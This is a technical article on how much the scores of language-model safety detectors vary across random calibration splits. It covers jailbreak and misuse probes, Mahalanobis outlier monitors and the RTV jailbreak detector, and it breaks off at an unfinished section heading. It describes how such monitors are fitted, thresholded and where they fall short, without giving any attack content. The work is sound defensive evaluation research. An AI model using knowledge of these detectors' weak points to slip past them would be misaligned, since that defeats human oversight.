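# Stability of safety detectors across random calibration splits: what the spread in AUROC and detection rate shows

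## What calibration data do in a safety detector, and how the detector is scored

A safety detector is a rule that gives each input a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The inputs are usually prompts to a large language model or the model's answers. The detector is meant to pick out harmful ones, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safety training. An operator may block a flagged input, return a stock reply, or pass it to a slower and more expensive check.

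Before testing a detector, developers compute both the score and the threshold from a set of examples called the calibration set. A different calibration set gives a somewhat different detector, so a published performance figure partly reflects the set its developers happened to use. Researchers can measure how much the choice matters by redrawing the calibration set at random several times and testing each resulting detector on the same examples.

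### Two detectors

The simplest detector that looks inside a language model is the linear probe. As the model reads a prompt it computes, at each of its layers, a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). These numbers are the model's activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a version that reads one layer from the middle of the model, takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, and averages over the tokens:

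f(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here S is the prompt, n is its number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is a list of weights. The probe adds a constant b, uses an S-shaped function to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number exceeds the threshold τ. Training picks w and b so that the number is near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for harmless ones. The probe's main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Google DeepMind drew on this work when it put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, although the designs that did best in the paper's tests were more complex than the linear probe.

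A linear probe needs harmful examples to learn from. A distance-based outlier detector needs only harmless ones, because its score measures how unusual an input is. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fit a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the activations of a model's final hidden layer on safe conversations. The score of a new conversation is its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution:

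d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the mean of the activations and Σ (here a matrix, no longer a sum) is their covariance, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. Because of the Σ⁻¹, a step of a given length adds more to the score in a direction in which safe conversations hardly differ from one another. Developers do not all feed this formula the same examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) takes the mean from safe examples only and the covariance from the whole training pool.

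### Three jobs for calibration examples

The first use of calibration data is to fit the score. The examples used for this, called fitting data, determine w and b in a probe, or μ and Σ in a distance-based detector. Adding a few examples can greatly change what a detector flags. Feng and colleagues combined their distance score with a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that they had machine-translated into Swahili. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the fitting data, it flagged 7.6%, and its average detection rate on the misaligned conversations in their benchmark was still 44.8%.

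Probes are also sensitive to the data they are fitted on. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect prompt injection, meaning instructions an attacker has planted in text that an AI agent reads. They kept the default threshold and changed only the training data, adding harmless cases to match the attacks. Across six open models, the false alarm rate on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27%. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately added a kind of example that had been missing from the fitting data. A random redraw from one pool normally changes the data much less, so the score would probably move less.

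The second job is to set the threshold. Threshold data are harmless calibration examples whose scores determine it. The developer decides what share of harmless inputs the detector may flag by mistake, scores the threshold data, and puts the threshold where that share of them lies above it. With 200 harmless examples and a tolerance of 5%, ten examples end up above the line. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

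τ(R, C) = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x; R), for x in C

where α is the tolerated share, R is the fitting data and C is the threshold data. (They call R "reference data" and keep the word "calibration" for C; here a calibration set covers both.) The notation makes the asymmetry easy to see. A change in C moves only the threshold. A change in R alters the scores themselves, and with them the distribution from which the threshold comes, so it can move everything.

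A threshold set from few examples has a lot of random error. In an extreme case, *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) allows 1% false alarms on only 40 to 47 harmless examples, so the threshold is in effect the highest score among them. Some developers also use harmful examples to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted error on a validation set, counting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks.

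With some care, the same examples can be used both to fit the detector and to set its threshold. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, build a distance-based detector from 200 clean examples. It measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next, compares those changes with what is typical of the clean examples, and combines the layers' scores into one Mahalanobis distance. Each of the 200 examples has already shifted the mean and covariance slightly towards itself, so it gets a lower score than a fresh harmless input would. A threshold set from these scores would be too low, and the detector would flag too much. Min and colleagues correct for this by leaving out one example at a time, refitting the covariance across layers on the other 199, and scoring the example they left out. They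 then take the threshold from the resulting 200 scores. They aimed for 10% false alarms, but in their tests on models with backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) the average rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the threshold rests on 200 examples, and part may be due to differences between the calibration prompts and the test prompts.

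The alternative is to use different examples for each job. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), which describes a detector of manipulated images sent to an image classifier, splits its harmless data into three parts. The first trains the detector's components, the second puts its two component scores on a common scale, and the third sets the threshold. Because the score is fixed before it is applied to the third part, the threshold examples have no more influence on it than future inputs will. If future harmless inputs come from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets stays within the tolerance. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each job.

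Third, calibration examples can decide settings, such as which of the model's layers the detector reads. Tehabsim and colleagues had 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples for their own linear probe. They picked the layer by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, checking on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every fifth had served as the check. Then they refitted the probe on all 1,600 examples at the chosen layer. *TrajGuard* (2026) selects eight layers with a separate set of jailbreaks that shares no prompts or attack templates with the evaluation set, because picking layers on the test examples would inflate the test result. The random starting point of training can also be a setting. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

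Unlike weights and thresholds, settings such as the choice of layer can change abruptly when the calibration data change. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, an unrestricted search for the best layer of one robot-control model chose layer 0 in four of five folds and another layer in the fifth. At layer 0, the model has only looked up its tokens. Two similar calibration sets can therefore produce detectors that read different parts of the model.

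Calibrating a detector is like setting up an instrument before taking measurements. In machine learning, calibration more commonly refers to how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. A classifier is well calibrated in that sense if, say, 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are harmful. A detector's score need not be a probability. For example, the Mahalanobis distances of Feng and colleagues typically run from 50 to 100.

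### Measuring performance

Suppose a finished detector scores a test set of three harmful and four harmless examples, separate from all the calibration data. The harmful examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful examples that the detector flags at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless examples that it flags. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags the harmful examples at 0.9 and 0.7 but misses the one at 0.4, and it flags no harmless examples, so the TPR is 2/3 and the FPR is 0. At 0.35, it flags all three harmful examples but also the harmless one at 0.6, so the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 1/4. Lowering the threshold step by step gives every combination of TPR and FPR that these seven scores allow.

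| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. In the example, the curve rises from the origin to a TPR of 2/3, runs right to an FPR of 1/4, rises to a TPR of 1, and runs right to an FPR of 1. AUROC is the area under this curve. Here the area consists of a rectangle of width 1/4 and height 2/3 and another of width 3/4 and height 1, so AUROC is 1/6 + 3/4 = 11/12, or about 0.92.

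AUROC is more usefully read as the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Three harmful and four harmless examples form twelve pairs. The harmful examples at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all four harmless ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than all but the harmless example at 0.6. The harmful example scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

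That count doesn't use a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 raises the detection rate from 2/3 to 1 but leaves the AUROC at 11/12. New threshold data can therefore change the detection rate and the FPR but not the AUROC.

New fitting data can change all of them. If a refitted detector gives the second harmful example 0.5 instead of 0.7 and leaves the other six scores unchanged, that example now scores below the harmless one at 0.6. The AUROC drops to 10/12, and the detection rate at a threshold of 0.65 falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A refit may also change the scale of the scores without changing their order. If it halves all seven scores, the AUROC is still 11/12, but the detection rate at a threshold of 0.65 falls to zero. Developers therefore need to recompute the threshold after every refit, as Tehabsim and colleagues do.

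A detector in use has one threshold, which is its operating point. People usually name an operating point by its target false-positive rate (FPR), as in "TPR at 1% FPR". The realized FPR is the rate the detector produces on new data, and it seldom matches the target exactly. Some studies force the two to match. Feng and colleagues set their threshold on the 2,160 safe conversations in the test set itself, so the FPR there is 1% by construction. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it doesn't show an operator how closely a threshold fixed in advance would have met the target FPR.

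A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a strict operating point. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful prompts, on Llama-3 and twelve families of jailbreak. Its AUROC averaged 0.962, but its detection rate averaged 74% at a target FPR of 5% and only 17% at a target of 1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose because they would flag a third or a half of all harmless traffic.

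### The question behind the test

The standard deviation of a set of numbers is their typical distance from their mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have if we repeated the sampling many times and recalculated the estimate each time.

Yun and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.95% against one type of attack, with a standard deviation of 0.102 points over five runs. This standard deviation describes the scatter among single runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the five-run mean is smaller, 0.102/√5 or about 0.05 points. A standard error is meaningful only if we specify what is resampled, and for a safety detector there are at least two candidates, the calibration examples and the test examples. The repeated-split test redraws the calibration examples while holding the test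 examples fixed.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) gives a small example of such a redraw. Under the same threshold rule, its detector's threshold was 2.386 on the original random partitions of a pool of examples and 2.374 on new partitions of that pool made with other random seeds. Whether a shift of 0.012 matters depends on how many test scores lie between the two values, so one looks at the detection rate as well as the threshold. A redraw from one pool tests only whether another calibration set of the same kind would have given the same result. It cannot expose the failure that *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports, where a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

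## How to run the repeated-split test

The repeated-split test applies one recipe for building a detector, including any choice of settings, to every random calibration set. The researcher needs a labelled pool of examples larger than one calibration set. For a detector that learns from both classes and aims for a false-positive rate of α, the steps are:

1. Remove duplicates from the pool, then set aside the test set. No later step may use it to fit the score, choose a setting or set the threshold.
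2. Draw n harmless and n harmful examples at random from the rest of the pool. These 2n examples are calibration split k. Save the random seed and the list of examples.
3. Fit the score sₖ on the split, from scratch.
4. Put the threshold τₖ where a share α of the split's threshold data scores above it.
5. Compute sₖ(x) for every example x in the test set.
6. Record the AUROC, the detection rate, the realized FPR and τₖ itself.
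7. Save every test score next to the identifier of its example.
8. Put the calibration examples back into the pool and return to step 2, until there are K detectors.
9. Report the mean and standard deviation of each metric over the K detectors, along with the K individual values.

Running the language model takes the most compute, but it has to process each prompt only once, because the researcher can store its activations and refit every detector from them. Reusing the stored activations also keeps rounding errors out of the comparison. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three language models at several numerical precisions and batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together) and applied the same probes to the activations from different runs. The tasks were spam and film-review sentiment, not safety. Probes that read the end of the prompt changed their classification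 on 0.08% of examples between runs. The rate was 2.76% for probes that read the twentieth output token, mostly because the two runs had by then produced different text. A researcher who had the model write new answers for every split would mistake such changes for effects of the calibration set.

The same experiment shows why step 7 matters. At the twentieth token, accuracy differed between runs by an average of 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the rate at which verdicts changed, because most switches from right to wrong were offset by switches from wrong to right. Two calibration splits can likewise produce detectors that each catch 95 of 100 attacks but miss different ones. With the saved scores, the researcher can see this difference and calculate the detection rate at another operating point without refitting anything. Twenty splits and 364 test examples produce 7,280 scores.

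The realized FPR should be reported with the detection rate because a split that happens to produce a low threshold will catch more attacks but also flag more harmless inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues report both at target FPRs of 1% and 5%. In one setting, they set the threshold using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and measured the realized FPR on other Dolly prompts. In another, they used real users' prompts for both steps.

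### Drawing the splits

Drawing a fixed number of examples from each class keeps variation in the class ratio from adding to the spread. If a researcher drew 200 examples from a large, evenly mixed pool without regard to class, the number of harmless ones would vary from split to split with a standard deviation of about seven. An operator who always collects 100 of each would not have that variation. The two numbers need not be equal, but they should match what the operator plans to calibrate on, such as 500 harmless and 50 harmful examples.

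Duplicates do the most damage when one copy lands in the calibration split and the other in the test set. In a distance-based detector, a harmless test prompt scores too low if the fitting data already contain it, so the realized FPR looks too low. The size of this error also changes from split to split, because each draw picks up different duplicates. Khatri removed duplicates from a collection of text messages, which left 5,159, and then assigned each message to training, validation or test by a hash, a number computed from its content. Identical texts always get the same hash, so two copies can't end up in different splits. In a repeated-split test, a researcher could fix the test set this way and draw the calibration splits at random from the remainder. Near-copies can still be separated, because their hashes usually differ. Jailbreak collections often contain many versions of one request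 or template, and all versions should go to the same side of the split.

Researchers often stop at K = 5 runs. If the results are roughly bell-shaped and the runs independent, a standard deviation estimated from K runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 35% for five runs and 16% for twenty. When each refit takes a second, there is little reason to stop at five. For learning algorithms fast enough to run ten times, *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) recommends splitting the data into random halves five times, training on each half and testing on the other, partly because this directly measures the variation due to the choice of training set.

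A larger K does not make up for a small pool, because splits drawn from a small pool share many of their examples. Two random draws of n examples from a pool of N share n²/N on average. With n = 100, that is 25 examples if the pool holds 400 and 80 if it holds 125. If the pool holds exactly 100, every split is the same and the standard deviation is zero, however sensitive the detector is to the choice of examples. A reader therefore needs to know the pool size for each class as well as K.

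### Choosing the layer again in every split

Some developers use the calibration data to choose the detector's layer, as Tehabsim and colleagues did for their linear probe. The researcher should then repeat that choice inside every split, using only that split's calibration examples. Choosing the layer once on the whole pool before drawing the splits lets each detector benefit from examples outside its own calibration set. It also hides whether the chosen layer would change from split to split. If the developer took the layer from earlier work or from separate data, it can stay fixed.

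The best layer may often change from split to split when several layers do almost equally well. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a probe that estimates how uncertain a language model is about each claim in its answer. To decide which layers it should read, they trained simple probes on single layers of Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. The best five lay between layers 21 and 26, with AUROCs from 0.893 to 0.897. With gaps that small, another training set could easily put a different layer first. The AUROC would hardly change, but the scores would come from different activations, so an old threshold might no longer fit them.

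*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) includes the search for settings among the sources of variation that researchers should ideally randomize, but notes that repeating the search often takes too much compute. Repeating it is usually feasible for a linear probe on stored activations, because 32 layers, five cross-validation folds and 20 splits come to 3,200 small fits. It would be much harder for SpanUQ. Zhang and colleagues tried 24 to 28 combinations of settings per language model, and training the chosen probe for Qwen3-14B took 9.3 hours on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, 24 combinations take about nine days, and five splits would need five such searches. A researcher who can't repeat the search should say that the layer stayed fixed, because the reported spread then excludes variation from choosing the layer.

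### Three designs that produce a "±"

Papers attach a mean and standard deviation to several different experiments. Riddle (1998), in lecture notes on machine learning, distinguishes variation from the training data and from randomness inside the learning algorithm, which an experimenter can measure only by running the algorithm several times, from variation in the test data, which depends on the size of the test set. The three common designs let different things vary:

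| What the researcher changes | Calibration data | Test data | Random choices in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration set only | vary | fixed | fixed, unless the seed changes too |
| Calibration and test sets together | vary | vary | fixed, unless the seed changes too |
| Optimizer's seed only | fixed | fixed | vary |

When only the calibration set changes, all detectors are scored on the same test examples, so the differences between them come from the calibration data. If training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, the researcher can use one seed throughout to isolate the effect of the data, or a new seed for each split to include both sources of variation. The second option shows what another developer following the same recipe might get.

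Redrawing the test set as well measures how much the whole experiment would vary. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) does this by changing a "data seed", which assigns examples to training, validation and test, while keeping a separate "model seed" fixed. In safety detection, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* divided one pool of stored examples 50/25/25 under each of five seeds, then repeated this under five new seeds without retuning the detector. It kept the two rounds of results separate and described the second as "not an independent dataset".

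The disadvantage is that one standard deviation now mixes two sources. If they are roughly independent, their variances add:

SD²(both) ≈ SD²(calibration) + SD²(test)

A researcher who wants to know whether a lucky calibration set produced the result should hold the test set fixed and redraw only the calibration set. Suppose the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.003 when only the calibration set is redrawn and 0.010 when only the test set is. Redrawing both gives about 0.0104, so the calibration set's contribution is very hard to detect. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible, because runs that share fewer random choices are less correlated and their average is a more reliable estimate of performance. That is good advice for a different goal, estimating how well a recipe performs on average.

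Changing only the optimizer's seed tests something narrower. Zhang and colleagues trained SpanUQ with five seeds on each of five language models, and for each model they evaluated all five probes on the same claims. The training data never changed. The standard deviation of the AUROC was between 0.005 and 0.017:

| Language model | AUROC in the main results (seed 42) | Mean ± SD over five seeds |
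| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.939 | 0.930 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.930 | 0.925 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.944 | 0.926 ± 0.017 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.936 | 0.928 ± 0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.884 ± 0.014 |

The main results use seed 42, the default throughout the paper, and on all five models that seed did better than the five-seed average. This may be because Zhang and colleagues picked each probe's settings by its AUROC on a development set. If they ran that search with seed 42, the chosen settings would partly be those that happened to suit that seed. The five-seed check showed that SpanUQ works with other seeds and that a typical run scores a little lower than the published one, but it cannot show what would happen with other training examples. Zhang and colleagues write that variance over seeds "primarily captures initialization noise".

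Changing the seed has no effect on some detectors, so a seed check can't measure their stability. For example, a Mahalanobis detector's mean and covariance come directly from a formula, so the same data always produce the same detector. Rerunning with the same seed only tests whether the code is deterministic. Khatri repeated an entire sweep of probe training on stored activations, and all 7,776 results were identical. As he points out, the rerun gave no information about other seeds.

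### A worked case: Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, ran a five-split test on a fixed test set. Their detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for jailbreaks in the activations of Llama-3-8B. It starts from the refusal direction, which earlier research had linked to the model's tendency to refuse. At each layer l, this direction is the difference between the mean activations of the harmful and the harmless calibration prompts:

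rₗ = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

RTV then measures how closely the activations of a new prompt x line up with that direction, at layers 18, 25 and 32 and at each of the last five tokens:

Fₗ,ₚ(x) = cos(rₗ, hₗ,ₚ(x))

where hₗ,ₚ(x) stands for the activations at layer l and token p. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Three layers and five tokens give 15 cosines per prompt. On average, those of the attack prompts lay near zero, between those of ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts.

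Next, Derya and Sunar compute a mean and a covariance of the 15 cosines for the harmless calibration prompts, and another mean and covariance for the harmful ones. A covariance matrix for 15 features has 120 distinct entries, and they had only 100 prompts per class to estimate them. Where the estimate makes the variance too small, the Mahalanobis distance comes out too large. They therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance S with a much simpler matrix:

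Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λvI

Here v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix, and a formula sets the weight λ from the data. The shrunken matrix is less extreme and safer to invert.

Each new prompt gets two Mahalanobis distances, d₊ to the harmless group and d₋ to the harmful group, and its score is the smaller one:

M(x) = min(d₊(x), d₋(x))

A prompt therefore scores high only if it resembles neither group. A plain harmful request scores low, and RTV is meant to let it through, presumably because safety training should already make the model refuse it. So when computing both AUROC and FPR, only attack prompts count as positives, and both ordinary classes count as negatives.

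The threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, pooled across both classes. The same 200 calibration prompts also determine the refusal directions, means and covariances. Derya and Sunar don't describe a correction like the leave-one-out scoring Min and colleagues use, so the realized FPR on new prompts is probably somewhat above 5%.

The test set held 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and 164 attack prompts. With the original calibration set, the median score was 2.7 for both the Alpaca and HarmBench prompts and 7.1 for the attack prompts. The AUROC was 0.9946. RTV detected all 164 attack prompts at 5% FPR and 133 of them (81.1%) at 1% FPR.

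Derya and Sunar drew five random calibration splits, each with 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 100 harmful ones from HarmBench, and evaluated the five resulting detectors on the same fixed test set. The AUROC was 0.994 ± 0.003. The detection rate at 5% FPR was 99.9% ± 0.2%, and the lowest rate was 99.4%, or 163 of the 164 attack prompts. RTV has no optimizer, so training seeds did not contribute to this spread. The three layers are part of RTV's definition and stayed the same across splits.

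Derya and Sunar do not report the individual values for the five splits or the spread of the detection rate at 1% FPR. The spread at 1% would have been more informative. At this rate, only two of 200 ordinary prompts may score above the threshold, so a few extreme scores determine the threshold, and the original detector already missed 31 attack prompts there. If they had published the five sets of test scores, 1,820 numbers in all, readers could calculate the spread themselves.

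They also leave out the thresholds, the realized FPRs and the sizes of the two pools, and they do not say whether the redraws excluded the test prompts. It is also unclear how they set the thresholds for these five detectors. RTV's definition takes the threshold from calibration scores, but in a separate experiment on calibration size they set it on the ordinary prompts in the test set. If they did so here, the ± 0.2% reflects changes in the score but not the error an operator would make by fixing the threshold in advance.

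## What the mean and standard deviation across splits estimate

A repeated-split test leaves the researcher with K values of each metric, a₁ to a_K, one per calibration split. Papers usually reduce them to a mean and a number after a "±" sign, which may be a standard deviation or a standard error. The common summaries are:

- mean: ā = (a₁ + … + a_K)/K
- split SD: s = √(Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² / (K − 1))
- standard error of the mean: s/√K
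- range: the largest aₖ minus the smallest

The split SD divides by K − 1 because ā is computed from the same K values and so lies closer to them than the long-run average does. Dividing by K would slightly underestimate the spread.

For RTV, which Derya and Sunar tested on five splits, the AUROC figures are:

| Summary | Question it answers | RTV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | How well does the recipe do on average over calibration sets? | 0.994 |
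| Split SD | How far from that average does one calibration set typically land? | 0.003 |
| Standard error | How precisely do these five splits fix the average? | 0.0013 |
| Range | How far apart were the best and the worst split? | not published |

### Which number an operator needs

An operator normally calibrates a detector once and then uses the result, so the split SD and the worst split are relevant to that operator, but the standard error is not. A researcher can make the standard error arbitrarily small by adding splits. With 500 splits, an SD of 0.003 gives a standard error of 0.00013, but the result from the next calibration set will still typically differ from the average by about 0.003.

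Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, writes that many authors report the standard error to make their data look less variable. Two intervals show the difference for RTV, if the AUROCs are roughly normal. With five splits the multiplier for 95% is 2.78, from Student's t distribution. The interval for the average is 0.994 ± 2.78 × 0.0013, or about ± 0.004. The interval for one new calibration set is

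ā ± 2.78 · s · √(1 + 1/K)

which comes to ± 0.009. Someone who reads "± 0.0013" as a 95% interval makes a further mistake. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, one standard error either side of the mean is a 68% confidence interval in large samples and only a 58% interval with three values. With five it is 63%.

The meaning of a reported spread depends on what was repeated as well as on the formula. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a study of training language models on hard mathematics problems, uses "±" in some tables for the standard error over three training runs and in others for the standard error over repeated tests of one trained model. It warns that the second kind "says nothing about whether a different training run would land near it". Three training runs scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of 500 problems. Their mean is 0.583, their SD 0.237,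 their standard error 0.137 and their range 0.438. The run closest to the mean is 0.105 away, and it is the only one within a standard error of it.

Three or five results fit in one sentence, so there is little reason to leave them out. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) found that most papers on the effects of randomness report a mean or standard deviation, sometimes only the mean, and that only a few report the best and worst runs. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends reporting the range of results over random seeds.

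A new split can do worse than the worst of the five already tested. If the splits are independent draws from one pool, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the probability that the new one is worst is 1/6. After twenty splits, the probability is 1/21. The range also tends to grow with the number of splits, K, so ranges from tests with different K are not comparable.

When a detector is tested on several kinds of attack, pooling all the results adds the differences between attack types to the SD. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) gives some SDs over 21 combinations of dataset and seed, and cautions that these include the differences between datasets. If a jailbreak detector catches 99% of one attack type and 60% of another on every split, the pooled SD is large even though the choice of calibration split had no effect. To measure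 stability, a researcher should first average over the attack types within each split and then take the SD across splits, or give a separate SD for each type.

### How precise an SD from five splits is

The split SD is itself an estimate. If the K values come from a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, then (K − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For K = 5, that quantity lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of repetitions. Solving for σ gives

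0.60 s < σ < 2.87 s

RTV's published SD of 0.003 is therefore compatible with a true split SD anywhere from 0.0018 to 0.0086. The interval extends further above the published value than below it, which should concern an operator because the true spread could be nearly three times as large.

| Splits (K) | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of s | Average range of K normal values, in true SDs |
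| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 3.73 |

Five splits are enough to rule out gross instability but far too few to rank detectors by stability. With five splits per detector, one SD must be at least 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant in a two-sided F test at the 5% level. An SD of 0.006 against one of 0.003 therefore does not show that the first detector is less stable.

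The last column of the table helps interpret Derya and Sunar's statement that AUROC "varies by only 0.003 across splits". The 0.003 is the SD, though many readers would take it for the gap between the best and worst splits. Five normally distributed values with an SD of 0.003 have an average range of 2.33 × 0.003, or about 0.007, so a best split of 0.997 and a worst of 0.990 would be unremarkable.

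### Working back to the five detection rates

RTV's detection rate at 5% FPR was 99.9% ± 0.2% across five splits. On its worst split, it caught 163 of the 164 attack prompts, so it missed at most one prompt on any split. A miss on one split would give a mean of 99.88%, which rounds to 99.9%, but misses on two would give 99.76%, which rounds to 99.8%. RTV therefore probably caught all 164 prompts on four splits and 163 on the other.

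The SD of those five rates is 0.27 points with a divisor of K − 1 and 0.24 points with a divisor of K. Only the second rounds to 0.2, so Derya and Sunar seem to have divided by K, the default in the Python library NumPy. This is an inference from rounded figures, as they do not give a formula. If they computed the AUROC's SD in the same way, dividing by K − 1 instead raises it from 0.003 to 0.0034, and the 95% interval for the true SD becomes 0.0020 to 0.0096.

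Dividing by 4 instead of 5 raises an SD from five values by 12%. This is much less than the sampling error, but the divisor is easy to state. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025), another study with five seeds, gives its formula with the divisor 4 and releases the values for each seed.

### Near the ceiling

No AUROC can exceed 1. The 95% interval for a new RTV calibration set, 0.994 ± 0.009, runs up to 1.003, so the normal approximation has already failed at the upper end. A split can be at most 0.006 better than the average, but it can be much worse, and the distribution probably has its longer tail on the low side. The SD carries no sign of this. Consider two sets of five invented AUROCs:

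- four splits at 0.9927 and one at 0.9994
- four splits at 0.9953 and one at 0.9886

Both sets of five AUROCs have a mean of 0.994 and an SD of 0.003. In the first set, one split has a higher AUROC than the other four. In the second, one split produced a detector that misorders 1.14% of positive-negative pairs, while the detectors from the other four misorder 0.47%.

An AUROC of 0.994 means that 0.6% of the pairs of attack and ordinary prompts are in the wrong order. RTV's 164 attack prompts and 200 ordinary ones form 32,800 pairs, so about 197 are in the wrong order, and one SD (0.003) is about 98 pairs. That SD is 0.3% of the AUROC but 50% of the error rate, and the second figure is closer to what an operator would notice.

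A detection rate near the ceiling can also hide changes in the scores. With 100 calibration prompts per class, RTV's threshold was 4.71 in one experiment. The median attack prompt scored 7.1, so RTV would still flag it if its score fell by a third. Refitting can therefore shift every score substantially while the detection rate stays at 100%. If RTV had also caught the last attack prompt on the fifth split, the SD would have been zero, but that would not show that calibration has no effect. A harder test set, on which the detector catches 80% of attacks, is better for detecting instability.

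### Splits that share examples

Two splits of 100 examples from a pool of 300 share about 33 examples. The resulting detectors agree partly because of this overlap, which would be absent if two operators each collected their own data.

For a statistic that behaves like an average, the size of the effect is known. When n examples come from a pool of N without replacement, the SD of their average across draws is

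√(1 − n/N)

times what it would be for fresh draws from the population. With n = 100 and N = 300, the factor is √(2/3), or 0.82. The correction is to divide by it, so an observed 0.0030 becomes 0.0037.

The standard error suffers more. All the splits inherit whatever is peculiar about the pool, and averaging over them cannot remove it. For the same statistic, the true standard error of the mean over K splits, as an estimate of the average over fresh calibration sets, is

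σ · √(n/N + (1 − n/N)/K)

where σ is the SD for fresh draws. With n = 100, N = 300 and K = 5 this is 0.68σ, while s/√K comes to about 0.37σ. The usual formula makes the mean look nearly twice as precise as it is.

Applying the correction to RTV requires the size of its pools. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, which holds about 52,000 instructions, so two draws of 100 rarely share even one. The harmful prompts came from a much smaller collection. *HarmBench* (2024) counts 510 distinct behaviours, and *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) breaks them down into 200 standard ones, 100 about copyright, 100 that come with a background text and 110 that involve images. RTV reads text, which leaves at most 400. The test set used 100 of these. If the random splits avoided the test prompts, the possibilities are:

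| Harmful prompts in use | Left after the test set | Shared by two draws of 100, on average | Factor on the SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 400 text behaviours | 300 | 33 | 0.82 |
| Standard and contextual, 300 | 200 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Standard only, 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the last case, all five random splits would contain the same 100 harmful prompts, and the published spread would come only from the harmless half. Derya and Sunar do not say which behaviours they used, so we can't tell which row applies. Even in the first case, the factor is only a guide. It applies to the harmful half of the calibration set, and it suits the parts of RTV that are averages, such as the refusal directions, better than a threshold that depends on a few high scores.

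### Eight data draws times eight training seeds

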